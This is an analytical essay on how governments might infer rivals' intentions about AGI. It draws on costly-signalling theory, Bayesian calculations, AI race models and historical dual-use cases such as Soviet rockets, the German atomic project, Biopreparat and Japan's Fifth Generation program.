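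Quek illustrates installment costs with a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost. Accounting for chip use would likewise take staff and money every year. Of CSET's examples, chip accounting probably reveals the most about intentions, though mainly because it would let outsiders see what a dominance seeker wants to hide, and less because of the expense.

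Quek's example of a reducible cost is bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce a country's losses if it fights, so a government that means to fight recovers part of the money. Interpretable models also recover some of their cost, because engineers can find faults in them more easily, but a country seeking dominance would benefit in the same way. Patell and Guest propose a cost that only a peaceful country could recover. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it threatened a rival's survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The proposal is far outside normal policy, and Patell and Guest admit that a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take its chips back by force.

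CSET also warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. A company might spend heavily on testing to satisfy corporate customers, and a foreign ministry might mistake the spending for a message from the company's government.

### Why a very large prize spoils a signal

Patell and Guest's main argument against sunk costs is that a dominance seeker would accept any loss that a security seeker would accept to reassure a rival. Suppose that a country is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, and that a frightened rival may start a preventive war to stop it. War would mean a loss of 10 for the country. Dominating others would be worth 50 to a dominance seeker and nothing to a security seeker. A security seeker would then give up as much as 10 to reassure the rival and avoid the war. A dominance seeker would give up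 as much as 60, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate others. Installment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

This seems to contradict Kydd, who found that some suitable first step always exists. But in Kydd's model the payoffs at the two meetings are proportional, while here the gain from betrayal at the second meeting can be disproportionately large. Suppose that trust is still 20 percent, but a dominance seeker can now gain 5 instead of 2 by betraying its partner at the second meeting. It will then imitate a security seeker at the first meeting unless that meeting is at least as important as the second. A security seeker, however, will not take the risk if the first meeting is more than two thirds as important as the second, so no first step can tell the two apart. With the other payoffs unchanged, this happens whenever the gain from betrayal exceeds about 3.3.

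Whether costly signals work therefore depends largely on how much AGI would be worth to a country that wanted to dominate others. James Fearon, who introduced the distinction between sunk costs and tied hands, doubts that it would be worth as much as people fear. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with a massive economic and military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the prize is limited and costly signals can still work. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If both governments wrongly believe the prize is overwhelming, each will discount the other's signals.

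Tied hands and reducible costs can still work when the prize is large, if the penalty for betrayal is even larger. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 50. A penalty of that size would also deter a dominance seeker, so the rival would be safer without having learned which type it faced. This may be the more promising route for governments that cannot read each other's intentions. The obstacle is again AI's effect on wealth and power. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.

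A rising country's cooperative gestures also reveal less about its intentions when it expects to become more powerful. Yoder notes that by the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, and that American observers could not tell why. China would have cooperated whether it had compatible goals or was waiting until it was stronger. A country that expects to lead in AI has the same reason to behave well until it does.

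Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which the rival government doubts whether AI could bring domination at all, or whether the United States would get there first. Such a government needs less reassurance to keep it from war, so modest measures might be enough.

### What commerce does to the evidence

The effect of commerce on signals is easier to see in a calculation with Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability after an observation. The probabilities below are illustrative. An observer starts with a 0.30 probability that a rival seeks dominance, then sees one of three things.

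| Observation | Probability if the rival seeks dominance | Probability if it seeks security | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability that it seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds a battle fleet | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| It builds a data center that pays for itself | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| It gives up a profitable deployment of AI | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

To check the first row, imagine 1,000 such rivals. Of the 300 that seek dominance, 270 build the fleet. Of the 700 that seek security, 210 build it. So 480 rivals build the fleet, and the share of them that seek dominance is 270/480, or 0.56.

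Seeing a data center raises the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.32. A dominance seeker is even more likely to build a data center than a fleet, but so is everyone else, because data centers make money. An observer who reacted to data centers as Britain reacted to German battleships would badly overestimate what they reveal about intentions.

Yoder describes the general problem as ambiguity about which issue motivates an act. China's push for control in the South China Sea could stem from an interest in natural resources, regional military power, control of maritime trade or national identity. The United States cares much more about some of these than others. A state that hopes to reassure a rival has an incentive to claim a harmless motive, as Hitler did before he occupied Prague. With AI, a harmless motive is nearly always available, because a state seeking dominance can say it built a data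 center for business, just as a state seeking security would truthfully say.

Giving up a profitable deployment lowers the estimate to 0.10. Suppose the rival had instead given up a prototype nobody wanted to buy, and that a dominance seeker would do this with probability 0.5 and a security seeker with probability 0.8. The estimate would fall only to 0.21. In these examples, commerce weakens the alarming signal and strengthens the reassuring one.

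The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first. Losing revenue hurts both types of rival. If the lost profit halved the chance that either would hold back, the probabilities would fall from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.25 and 0.4. The observer would still end at 0.21, because the ratio between them would be the same. Lost profit strengthens the signal only if a dominance seeker minds the loss more than the other type does. It might do so if the deployment would have made foreign customers dependent on its systems or paid for its next, more powerful model. An observer therefore needs to know what the rival would have gained from the deployment, as well as how much revenue it gave up.

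Markets can also make a leader's words more credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a formal model in which companies make expensive changes because they expect two governments to cooperate. A leader who planned to break the agreement would be causing those companies to waste money, so if the leader is unwilling to do that, a simple statement of intent becomes believable. For example, if a government promised to keep allowing exports of AI chips, its chipmakers might expand their factories to supply foreign buyers. The result requires intense competition among the companies and sufficiently costly changes, and market imperfections weaken it. It would also fail if the leader cared more about denying AI to a rival than about the losses of a few chipmakers.

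### Restraint with other motives, and restraint in secret reverse

A company may hold back a product for reasons unrelated to other countries, such as a shortage of chips or fear of lawsuits. If such a reason arises 30 percent of the time for either type of rival, and the earlier probabilities apply the rest of the time, the chance of seeing restraint rises to 0.37 for a dominance seeker and 0.58 for a security seeker. Restraint then lowers the estimated probability that the rival seeks dominance from 0.30 to 0.21, rather than to 0.10 as before.

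*The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, but gave selected technology partners access. A foreign analyst could see this as caution or as a head start for the partners.

Restraint in AI is also easy to reverse. A navy that scraps a battleship no longer has it, but a company that keeps a model off the market can still give it to an army. Suppose that security seekers never fake restraint, but that dominance seekers fake it half the time when they are unwilling to hold back. A dominance seeker then appears restrained with probability 0.10 plus half of 0.90, or 0.55. Because this is higher than the security seeker's 0.40, an observer who sees apparent restraint should raise the estimated probability that the rival seeks dominance from 0.30 to 0.37. If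 dominance seekers instead fake restraint one time in three, both types appear restrained with probability 0.40, and the observer should leave the estimate at 0.30.

Restraint therefore reassures outsiders only if they can check it. Patell and Guest identify two claims that a rival would have to believe. The first is that the AI systems it knows about lack dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them. The second is that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about, and checking this could mean tracking large amounts of compute across the country. Even the first claim can go out of date, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

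An observer will also often see no restraint. In the original example, a security seeker gives up the profitable deployment only 40 percent of the time. Yoder emphasises that gestures of reassurance are risky for honest states too, since they may leave them more exposed to rivals or third parties. A company that holds back a model may lose its customers to a competitor in another country. If the observer sees no restraint, the estimated probability of hostile aims should rise only from 0.30 to 0.39, so treating the absence of a gesture as proof of hostile aims would be a mistake.

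### When the rival's aims can change

All these calculations concern what the rival wants when it sends the signal. Rosato's strongest objection was that present intentions are a poor guide to later ones, and this objection is stronger when aims change quickly.

Suppose a rival can be one of two types, with the same yearly chance of switching in either direction. An observer is 90 percent confident that it is a security seeker and then receives no further evidence. If the chance of switching is 5 percent, confidence falls to 86 percent after one year (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05) and 79 percent after three. If the chance is 25 percent, confidence falls to 70 percent after one year, 60 percent after two and 55 percent after three, which is little better than a coin toss.

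Even the slower rate can matter. In the Stag Hunt with a value of −3 for coming second, a government did better by racing once the chance that its rival would race exceeded one fifth. If only dominance seekers race, a government that is 79 percent confident its rival seeks security still faces a 21 percent chance of a race, which is just over the threshold. It would start racing even though its rival had done nothing new.

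New evidence can keep the observer's confidence from falling. At the 5 percent rate, confidence stays at 90 percent if the observer sees one new sign a year that is about one and a half times as probable from a security seeker as from a dominance seeker. At the 25 percent rate, the sign has to be almost four times as probable. Giving up a profitable deployment is about that strong a sign, but few companies could afford to do it every year. Installment costs have an advantage here because the sender keeps incurring them. Patell and Guest make the same case for continuous diplomacy, which can renew assurances even though each conversation proves little.

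Nobody has measured how often aims for AI change, and the chance of their becoming more aggressive may differ from the chance of their becoming less so. Patell and Guest suspect that adversaries will expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance. In their model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm from the war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination is ten times as bad as war, the limit is 10 percent. If aims have a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year and never turn back, the chance that they have turned aggressive is just under 10 percent after two years and 14 percent after three.

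They present this as a way tied hands can fail, but their own model gives reason to qualify this. In the solution they start from, the penalty for betrayal is large enough to deter a dominance seeker. A security seeker that became one would face the same penalty and would still hold back, unless the prize had also grown. Changing aims therefore do more harm to signals that work by revealing what a government wants than to binding penalties.

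### Why the race models do not answer the question

The best-known formal models of technology races deal with knowledge of capabilities, so they don't directly show whether rivals are better off knowing each other's intentions.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), models several teams competing to build powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. Each team is therefore tempted to cut safety to get ahead, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

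Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, generalise the model for two states and add luck. A better score makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee victory, and the size of the advantage depends on what they call decisiveness. By their formula, a state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and an 88 percent chance if it is 10. They compare races in which neither state knows either side's capabilities, each knows only its own, or both know both.

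They find that knowledge of the rival's capability can reduce danger or increase it. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. This is a problem for Sarah Kreps's argument, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. A transparent race might well be safer if small leads matter little, but transparency about capabilities could make the race more dangerous if the two countries are close and a small lead in AGI would decide everything.

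The wartime atomic bomb shows how different knowing a rival's intentions can be from knowing its progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Einstein had little doubt that Nazi Germany was hostile, but he did not know how far its bomb project had progressed.

The models leave out uncertainty about intentions, so their results on transparency do not show what would happen if governments learned each other's aims. They do suggest some caution in inferring aims from conduct. A security seeker might hide its capabilities because it fears that revealing a close race would make both sides reckless, so secrecy is weak evidence of hostile aims. Cutting safety is also weak evidence, since it can be a response to a close competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic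 Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, where the players rush to deploy AGI however large the shared catastrophe might be. If a security seeker would rush too, rushing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of hostile aims.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model represents intentions indirectly, through a number called enmity, which is how much a state loses if its rival wins the race and no disaster occurs. The model treats enmity as fixed and known, but in practice a government would have to estimate it from what it thought the rival would do after winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, also finds that a state's willingness to use a risky technology depends on how adversarial the competitors are.

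The earlier probabilities give a rough idea of how much a misreading could matter. Suppose that losing to a dominance seeker means an enmity of 1 and losing to a security seeker an enmity of 0.2. If each government puts the probability that the other seeks dominance at 0.30, the average enmity is 0.44. If both then see something as alarming as the battle fleet and raise their estimates to 0.56, average enmity rises to 0.65. In the version of the model where neither state knows any capabilities, safety is inversely proportional to enmity until it reaches its maximum. If safety starts below that maximum, both governments would cut it by about a third, even if both were security seekers and neither had gained any capability.

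## How states read earlier dual-use technologies

Governments had to judge their rivals' rockets, reactors and vaccine factories long before they had to judge AI laboratories. These technologies resemble AI more than battleships do, because they served both civilian and military purposes. Their history shows when outsiders could tell the two purposes apart and what happened when they guessed wrong.

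### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers the broadest comparison, covering 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from torpedoes to cyber weapons. Five appear twice because they changed character at some point, which makes 29 episodes. For each, Vaynman and Volpe ask whether the technology itself made it easier or harder for states to agree on limits.

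They score every episode on two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It has four attributes:

- Physical characteristics. Heavy guns and armor set a warship apart from a freighter. The nerve agent sarin and the antifreeze ingredient ethylene glycol are both clear, colorless liquids.
- Development pathways. A country that wants nuclear power and a country that wants a bomb take the same steps until the last stage, when one of them builds the weapon.
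- Deployment patterns. In the 1970s the superpowers launched space rockets from open pads and kept their missiles in underground silos.
- Conversion speed. The longer it takes to turn a civilian plant or vehicle to military use, the more time other states have to notice.

The second property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks, but a visit to a drone factory could expose weak points in many other drones, as well as trade secrets.

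Together the two properties give four zones.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2 | Agreements with few obstacles, as on long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6 | Agreements if states accept intrusive inspections, as on nuclear technology |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16 | Agreements that states check from a distance, as on warships between the world wars |
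| Dead zone | Low | High | 5 | Hardly any agreements. Drones and cyber weapons are examples |

In the dead zone, states need inspectors to detect cheating, but letting them in is too great a security risk. In a 1984 report on anti-satellite weapons, the Reagan administration said that a full ban was impossible to verify because ordinary spacecraft could attack satellites, and that inspections would reveal too much about American forces and industry.

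Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, and five are inconclusive. None contradicts the theory, but they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. For example, they count the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary lists no attempt to negotiate one. The individual histories are more persuasive than the tally, and the history of rockets is the most useful for AI.

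### How American analysts learned to tell launchers from missiles

In the 1950s the Soviet Union had no separate space rocket and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a modified R-7 intercontinental missile. The Americans likewise put early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles, as Vaynman and Volpe recount in an appendix to their article. The overlap hid a rocket's purpose but helped to reveal its capability. A *National Intelligence Estimate* written shortly before 1960, and since published by the State Department, combined data from missile tests and space launches to work out the design of the Soviet missile.

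By December 1962, American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities but still could not separate the space program from the missile force, because "the two programs have used the same boosters and launching facilities". The overlap mattered in 1964, when the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. Each side would have declared the plants that made missiles and space boosters, announced its launches in advance, and let foreign observers examine a rocket before it took off. The Soviet Union refused the inspections and the talks failed.

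Vaynman and Volpe mainly blame the difficulty of telling launchers from missiles, but they mention other causes in their appendix. Moscow expected to catch up soon and did not want to lock in its inferiority. American officials privately doubted that they wanted Soviet inspectors near their own warheads.

Then the designs diverged. Space engineers built larger rockets to lift heavier loads, filled them with liquid fuel on the pad, and could wait days for good weather. Generals wanted missiles that would survive an attack and fly at short notice, so they put them in hardened silos at remote sites, and later on mobile launchers. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell space rockets from missiles. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to changes in the rockets rather than to better spy satellites. They cite the 1971 estimate, which explained that more complicated missions had required the Soviets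 to build distinct boosters and launch facilities. During the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections.

The analysts also seem to have been right. The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain* reviews the American estimates and finds very little missing or wrong. By about 1967 the analysts had determined that the Soviet program to land people on the moon was not competitive with America's Apollo program. So in at least one technology race, a government knew its rival was behind while the race was still on.

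Moscow gave many satellites the name Cosmos to obscure what they were for. *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (Richelson, 2015) explains that U.S. analysts could still identify the satellites' missions from their orbits, their launch sites and the wording of official announcements. Analysts also studied two Soviet documentaries about cosmonauts to learn the layout of a secret launch center.

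American intelligence saw much less of what happened before a Soviet rocket reached the pad than after. According to the 1971 estimate, it could observe only a small part of the research behind any new system and could not confidently predict Soviet spending more than about four years ahead. It also missed the first launch of the N1, the giant Soviet moon rocket, in February 1969. AI has no equivalent of a rocket arriving at the pad, so observers may have to judge it entirely at the development stage, where American intelligence was weakest.

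It is also easier to tell a space launcher from a missile than to tell peaceful aims from military ones. A Defense Intelligence Agency fact book describes one Soviet launcher as a modified missile with an extra stage. The launcher carried cosmonauts, moon probes and reconnaissance satellites. According to a 1973 analysis in the Nixon Library, most Soviet space launches since about the mid-1960s had carried satellites with military or intelligence missions. An analyst who assumed a launch was peaceful because the rocket was a space launcher would therefore usually have been wrong.

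The divergence came from the superpowers' choices, and other countries have chosen differently. Hayes (1997), in *Space Power Interests*, still called space launchers identical to intercontinental missiles "in many respects", and worried about industrializing states that might acquire them. Vaynman and Volpe note that China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, which elsewhere only the military uses. How easily observers can tell civilian from military uses therefore depends partly on how a country organizes its industry.

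### Spacecraft became harder to read

Spacecraft changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s each satellite did one job, and American analysts were fairly good at working out what it was. In 1963 they estimated that the Soviet Union had no plans to put nuclear weapons in orbit in the near term. According to a 1966 report, hiding such a program would be "extremely difficult". In 1967 the superpowers banned such weapons in the Outer Space Treaty, without providing for inspection.

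From the 1970s, a single spacecraft could do many jobs, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets feared that the American Space Shuttle could attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, they repeatedly asked to add the Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but they could not devise a way for the Soviets to check this. The Americans had the same worry about Soviet spacecraft, and three rounds of talks in ten years produced no agreement.

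In these two histories, states could tell what a technology was for when it was specialized, but not when it was general. Military and civilian rockets became distinguishable when generals and explorers needed different machines, while military and civilian spacecraft stopped being distinguishable when one machine could serve both purposes. AGI would be general by definition, so on this evidence AI's purpose should become harder to read as it approaches AGI.

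### The forecast for AI and its limits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect AI to spread so widely that a government would fear showing its algorithms to anyone. They call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They propose that states instead agree on how they may use AI, because others can see the effects of an action without inspecting the system behind it. But others can then respond only after the damage is done.

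This forecast is less informative about reading intentions than it may seem, because Vaynman and Volpe measure whether states reached agreements, not whether they judged their rivals correctly. A state can do either without the other. The 1963 estimate about weapons in orbit was sound before any treaty existed, while in 1972 the United States signed a treaty on biological weapons after badly misjudging what the Soviet Union intended to do with them.

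The study also covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It excludes components, means of production, and technologies that improve other weapons. It leaves out both semiconductors and high-performance computers, although Vaynman and Volpe say these technologies would score low on distinguishability and high on integration. They describe AI as an "enabling technology", so they are extending their theory to a kind of technology that their data omit.

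The exclusion was reasonable. States have little to gain from jointly limiting something as useful as semiconductors, so the lack of a treaty would prove nothing about inspections. But the same reasoning weakens the forecast, since governments may fail to agree on limits to AI because they do not want them.

### Which parts of an AI system could reveal its purpose

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies distinguishability to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Hickey, who was at OpenAI, argues that a single score for AI is too crude because distinguishability differs between stages of a model's life.

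| Stage | How easily outsiders could tell civilian from military use | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Very hard for algorithms, hard for data, somewhat easier for compute | Tracking compute and sharing information between laboratories |
| Capabilities | Harder as models become more general | Standard tests of what a model can do, including military tasks |
| The system built around the model | Easy for military hardware, moderately hard for software | Limits on particular weapons, and clear test procedures for defense use |
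| Deployment | Easier if armies and companies use specialized versions, harder if civilian advances carry over | Agreed red lines and rules for how companies work with the military |

Developers first train a model on a large, varied body of data, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set chosen for particular tasks. The smaller set is better evidence of the model's purpose, because a collection of satellite images of missile sites, for example, has few civilian uses. But fine-tuning is cheap, so a government could show inspectors a civilian model and adapt it for military use after they left.

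Intentions are easiest to read from hardware because weapons are still specialized. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American system that defends against short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported stationing it in the Black Sea because it would do little against Russian missiles and was plainly meant for Iran's. Its limits made the American assurance believable. A general AI model that could track one kind of missile might be able to track others, although it would still need a suitable interceptor.

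Hickey's boldest proposal is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the treaty that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Governments would test each other's models, starting with their allies'. This would be simple for models already on sale but much harder for military or unreleased models, whose test results could themselves be secret.

Hickey also suggests measuring how much a given improvement in civilian AI improves military AI. In 2024, Hickey thought the effect was small because armies had hardly begun to use foundation models. Reports that American planners used a 20-month-old commercial model for operations in Iran suggest that the effect has grown.

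The scheme's main weakness as a guide to AGI is that the easiest stages to read come last. By the time a model is inside a weapon, its owner has already made most of the important decisions. The scheme also separates civilian from military use, but that is only one of the things a rival would want to know. A company could build AGI for entirely civilian reasons and still give its country a commanding lead. Foreign governments would want to know what the country meant to do with that lead, and they could not infer this from a civilian label.

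### The German atomic project: a race against a program that had stalled

Einstein's regret about the atomic bomb concerned a German program that outsiders had good reason to fear. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that an institute in Berlin was repeating American experiments. After Germany occupied Norway, it ordered more heavy water, which some reactors can use, from a plant that also made hydrogen for fertilizer.

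Scientists in Britain and the United States inferred that Germany was trying to build an atomic bomb and might be ahead. Each observation behind this inference was also consistent with a research program on nuclear energy, which any country with good physicists would have wanted. The observations were therefore weaker evidence of a bomb program than they seemed at the time.

The German army took charge of uranium research in 1939. But early in 1942 it judged that the work could not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and returned most of the research to civilian bodies. That June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who approved only modest support. German physicists kept trying to build a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The army's decision about resources mattered more than whether Heisenberg wanted to make a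 bomb, which historians still debate.

The American effort became a major industrial undertaking in the same year that Germany scaled down its own. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people.

Some indirect evidence correctly suggested that Germany had no crash program to build an atomic bomb. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, checked the lecture lists that German universities published and found most of the physicists in their usual posts, teaching their usual subjects. By early 1944 British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger proof. He got it in November 1944, when an American mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

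One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. The others continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, even though Japan had never been the reason for starting the project.

### Biopreparat: a weapons program inside civilian industry

Hiding arms work in civilian industry is an old practice. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to work out which of Germany's roughly 7,000 relevant factories were making arms, and the firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. The Soviet Union hid biological weapons work in civilian industry on a much larger scale.

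In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no inspections. Soon afterward it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially belonged to the civilian biotechnology industry. The network made medicines and vaccines, but it also developed plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. Ken Alibek, once its first deputy director, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

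American negotiators knew how difficult it was to separate civilian from military biology, but they accepted the treaty partly because of how they judged Soviet intentions. As Vaynman and Volpe explain in their appendix, the United States saw little military value in biological weapons and had already decided to end its own program, so it assumed that the Soviet Union had few incentives to cheat. Soviet leaders had reached a different conclusion about the weapons' military value.

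The first major warning of the Soviet biological weapons program came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials correctly suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Even the officials who were right about Sverdlovsk learned only of a military site from it. The size of the program in civilian industry became clear after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

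An unsuccessful search for a weapons program reveals little when a technology has low distinguishability. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has a secret program, looks for it and finds nothing. If the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting a real program, the estimate falls to about 4 percent. If it had a 20 percent chance, the estimate falls only to about 26 percent.

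The Soviets misread the United States too. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were also cheating until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of it. The United States had stopped, but not visibly enough to persuade the people running the Soviet program.

### Japan's Fifth Generation: a commercial plan read as a bid for dominance

The third misreading had little to do with secrecy. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo and presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines were meant to reason from stored knowledge, understand ordinary language and run many operations in parallel. The ministry opened a research institute in 1982, and Japan's large computer companies lent it staff.

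Because Japan's government had already helped Japanese companies succeed in steel, cars and memory chips, many foreigners concluded that Japan would now take over computing. In 1983 *The Fifth Generation*, by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could gain economic dominance through AI and called for a national response.

Japanese planners said openly that they wanted to lead in computing and to stop being known as imitators. But their plan was a research project with a budget of roughly $400 million over a decade, and its organizers did not know whether their approach would work. Observers who were alarmed by the plan treated these hopes as a forecast of Japan's power.

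The institute did build parallel computers that ran its logic programs at high speed. By then ordinary computers had become fast and cheap, and few customers wanted the specialized machines. When the main project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. A government trying to dominate others through AI would be unlikely to give away software it considered valuable, but by 1992 this software was not worth much.

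The foreign response to the Japanese plan was larger than the threat. American companies formed a research consortium under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency. Britain and the European Community started their own programs. DARPA, the American defense research agency, used the civilian Japanese plan to help win support for Strategic Computing, a military AI program that spent about $1 billion over the following decade. Its early goals included a self-driving military vehicle and an AI assistant for fighter pilots. DARPA had its own reasons for wanting these, so the Japanese plan was only part of the reason for the program.

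### What a rival thinks the technology can do

These three programs are well known because outsiders misread them, so they cannot show how often governments get such judgments wrong. American estimates of the Soviet moon program, for example, were good. But in all three cases, observers assumed that the rival shared their own view of a technology, a source of error that is rare in contests over territory. Allied physicists thought that a bomb could be built during the war and assumed that the Germans thought so too. American officials considered germs poor weapons and expected Soviet officials to agree. Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that reason from stored knowledge, was more willing than most to believe that Japan's machines would work.

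In 1914, Germany's enemies could misjudge how badly it wanted Belgium, but both sides knew that Belgium existed and roughly what controlling it would be worth. With AGI, a government's aim depends on whether its leaders think the technology is possible, how soon they expect it, and whether they think it would be decisive. An American official who is convinced that AGI is near will tend to see a race in Chinese data centers, even if the Chinese officials who approved them expected only better software. An American official who thinks AGI is a fantasy could likewise overlook a real race.

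Such beliefs can also change without any outward sign. The German army gave up on a wartime bomb after an internal review, but most of the physicists kept working with uranium. Almost three years passed before the Americans had proof of that decision.

Observers can look for the practical consequences of a belief, as Peierls did with his lecture lists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly took the free movement of AI researchers as evidence against a race. This method suits programs that have to pull people out of their normal jobs. It would have failed against Biopreparat, whose scientists had civilian jobs as cover. AI is closer to Biopreparat, though without the deception, because the people who would build AGI already work for the companies that sell chatbots. A government could therefore decide to race without moving many of them.

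Mistakes about a rival's technology are also harder to undo than mistakes about its troops. A government that mobilizes against an invasion that never comes can send its soldiers home. Eight months before the United States tested its first atomic bomb, it learned that Germany didn't have one, but by then it had the factories, the scientists and most of the knowledge. A government that built AGI because it had misread a rival would still have AGI after discovering the mistake, and the rival would then have a real reason to want it too.

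## What official documents and speeches show about AI aims

Bethmann-Hollweg's September Programme of 1914 was an internal paper, but China's State Council and the White House publish their AI plans. The officials who write these plans know that rivals will read them. If a state with the opposite aim would have been about as likely to publish the same plan, the plan is hardly evidence of either aim.

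The Chinese government uses its plans to tell ministries, provinces and state banks what to support. If it filled a plan with false priorities to fool Washington, it would misdirect its own officials, so these plans are more credible than summit speeches. But a government can publish an honest plan for one purpose and keep quiet about another. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat, for example, made vaccines while secretly developing biological weapons.

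Repeated official plans add little evidence about a government's AI aims. Suppose a government that only wants to spread AI through its economy would publish a plan for doing so with probability 0.95. One that is secretly racing to AGI might publish the same plan with probability 0.80, because it wants productive factories too. The plan is then about 1.2 times as likely to come from the first kind of government as from the second, if both kinds were equally likely beforehand. Ten independent plans would raise that ratio to about 5.6, but if ministries and provinces copy their priorities from the central leadership, ten plans may provide little more evidence than one.

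### One Chinese term, two English meanings

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party stressed the development of 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". The term can therefore refer either to artificial general intelligence or to AI that merely does many kinds of task, which English speakers would call general-purpose AI.

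In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk examined the phrase 通用人工智能 in a staged debate about whether China was racing to AGI. Two invented characters, a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", argue from real evidence. The Believer says that everyone was talking about AGI in 2023, so the Politburo must at least have discussed AI with human-level intelligence. The Skeptic replies that Party newspapers usually clarify a big announcement afterward. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, a *People's Daily* op-ed referred to it and contrasted 通用人工智能 with "specialized AI". The op-ed was about systems that can do multiple tasks, which it described as being at an early stage.

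The clarification is better evidence than the original phrase. Suppose a racing government has a 90 percent chance of using the phrase and a 30 percent chance of allowing such a modest explanation, while for a government interested in useful software the chances are 70 and 60 percent. An observer who began with even odds would raise the probability of a race to 56 percent after the Politburo meeting, then lower it to 39 percent after the op-ed.

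The vague phrase may also have suited leaders who had not decided what they wanted. If so, even a perfect translation would not reveal a settled aim.

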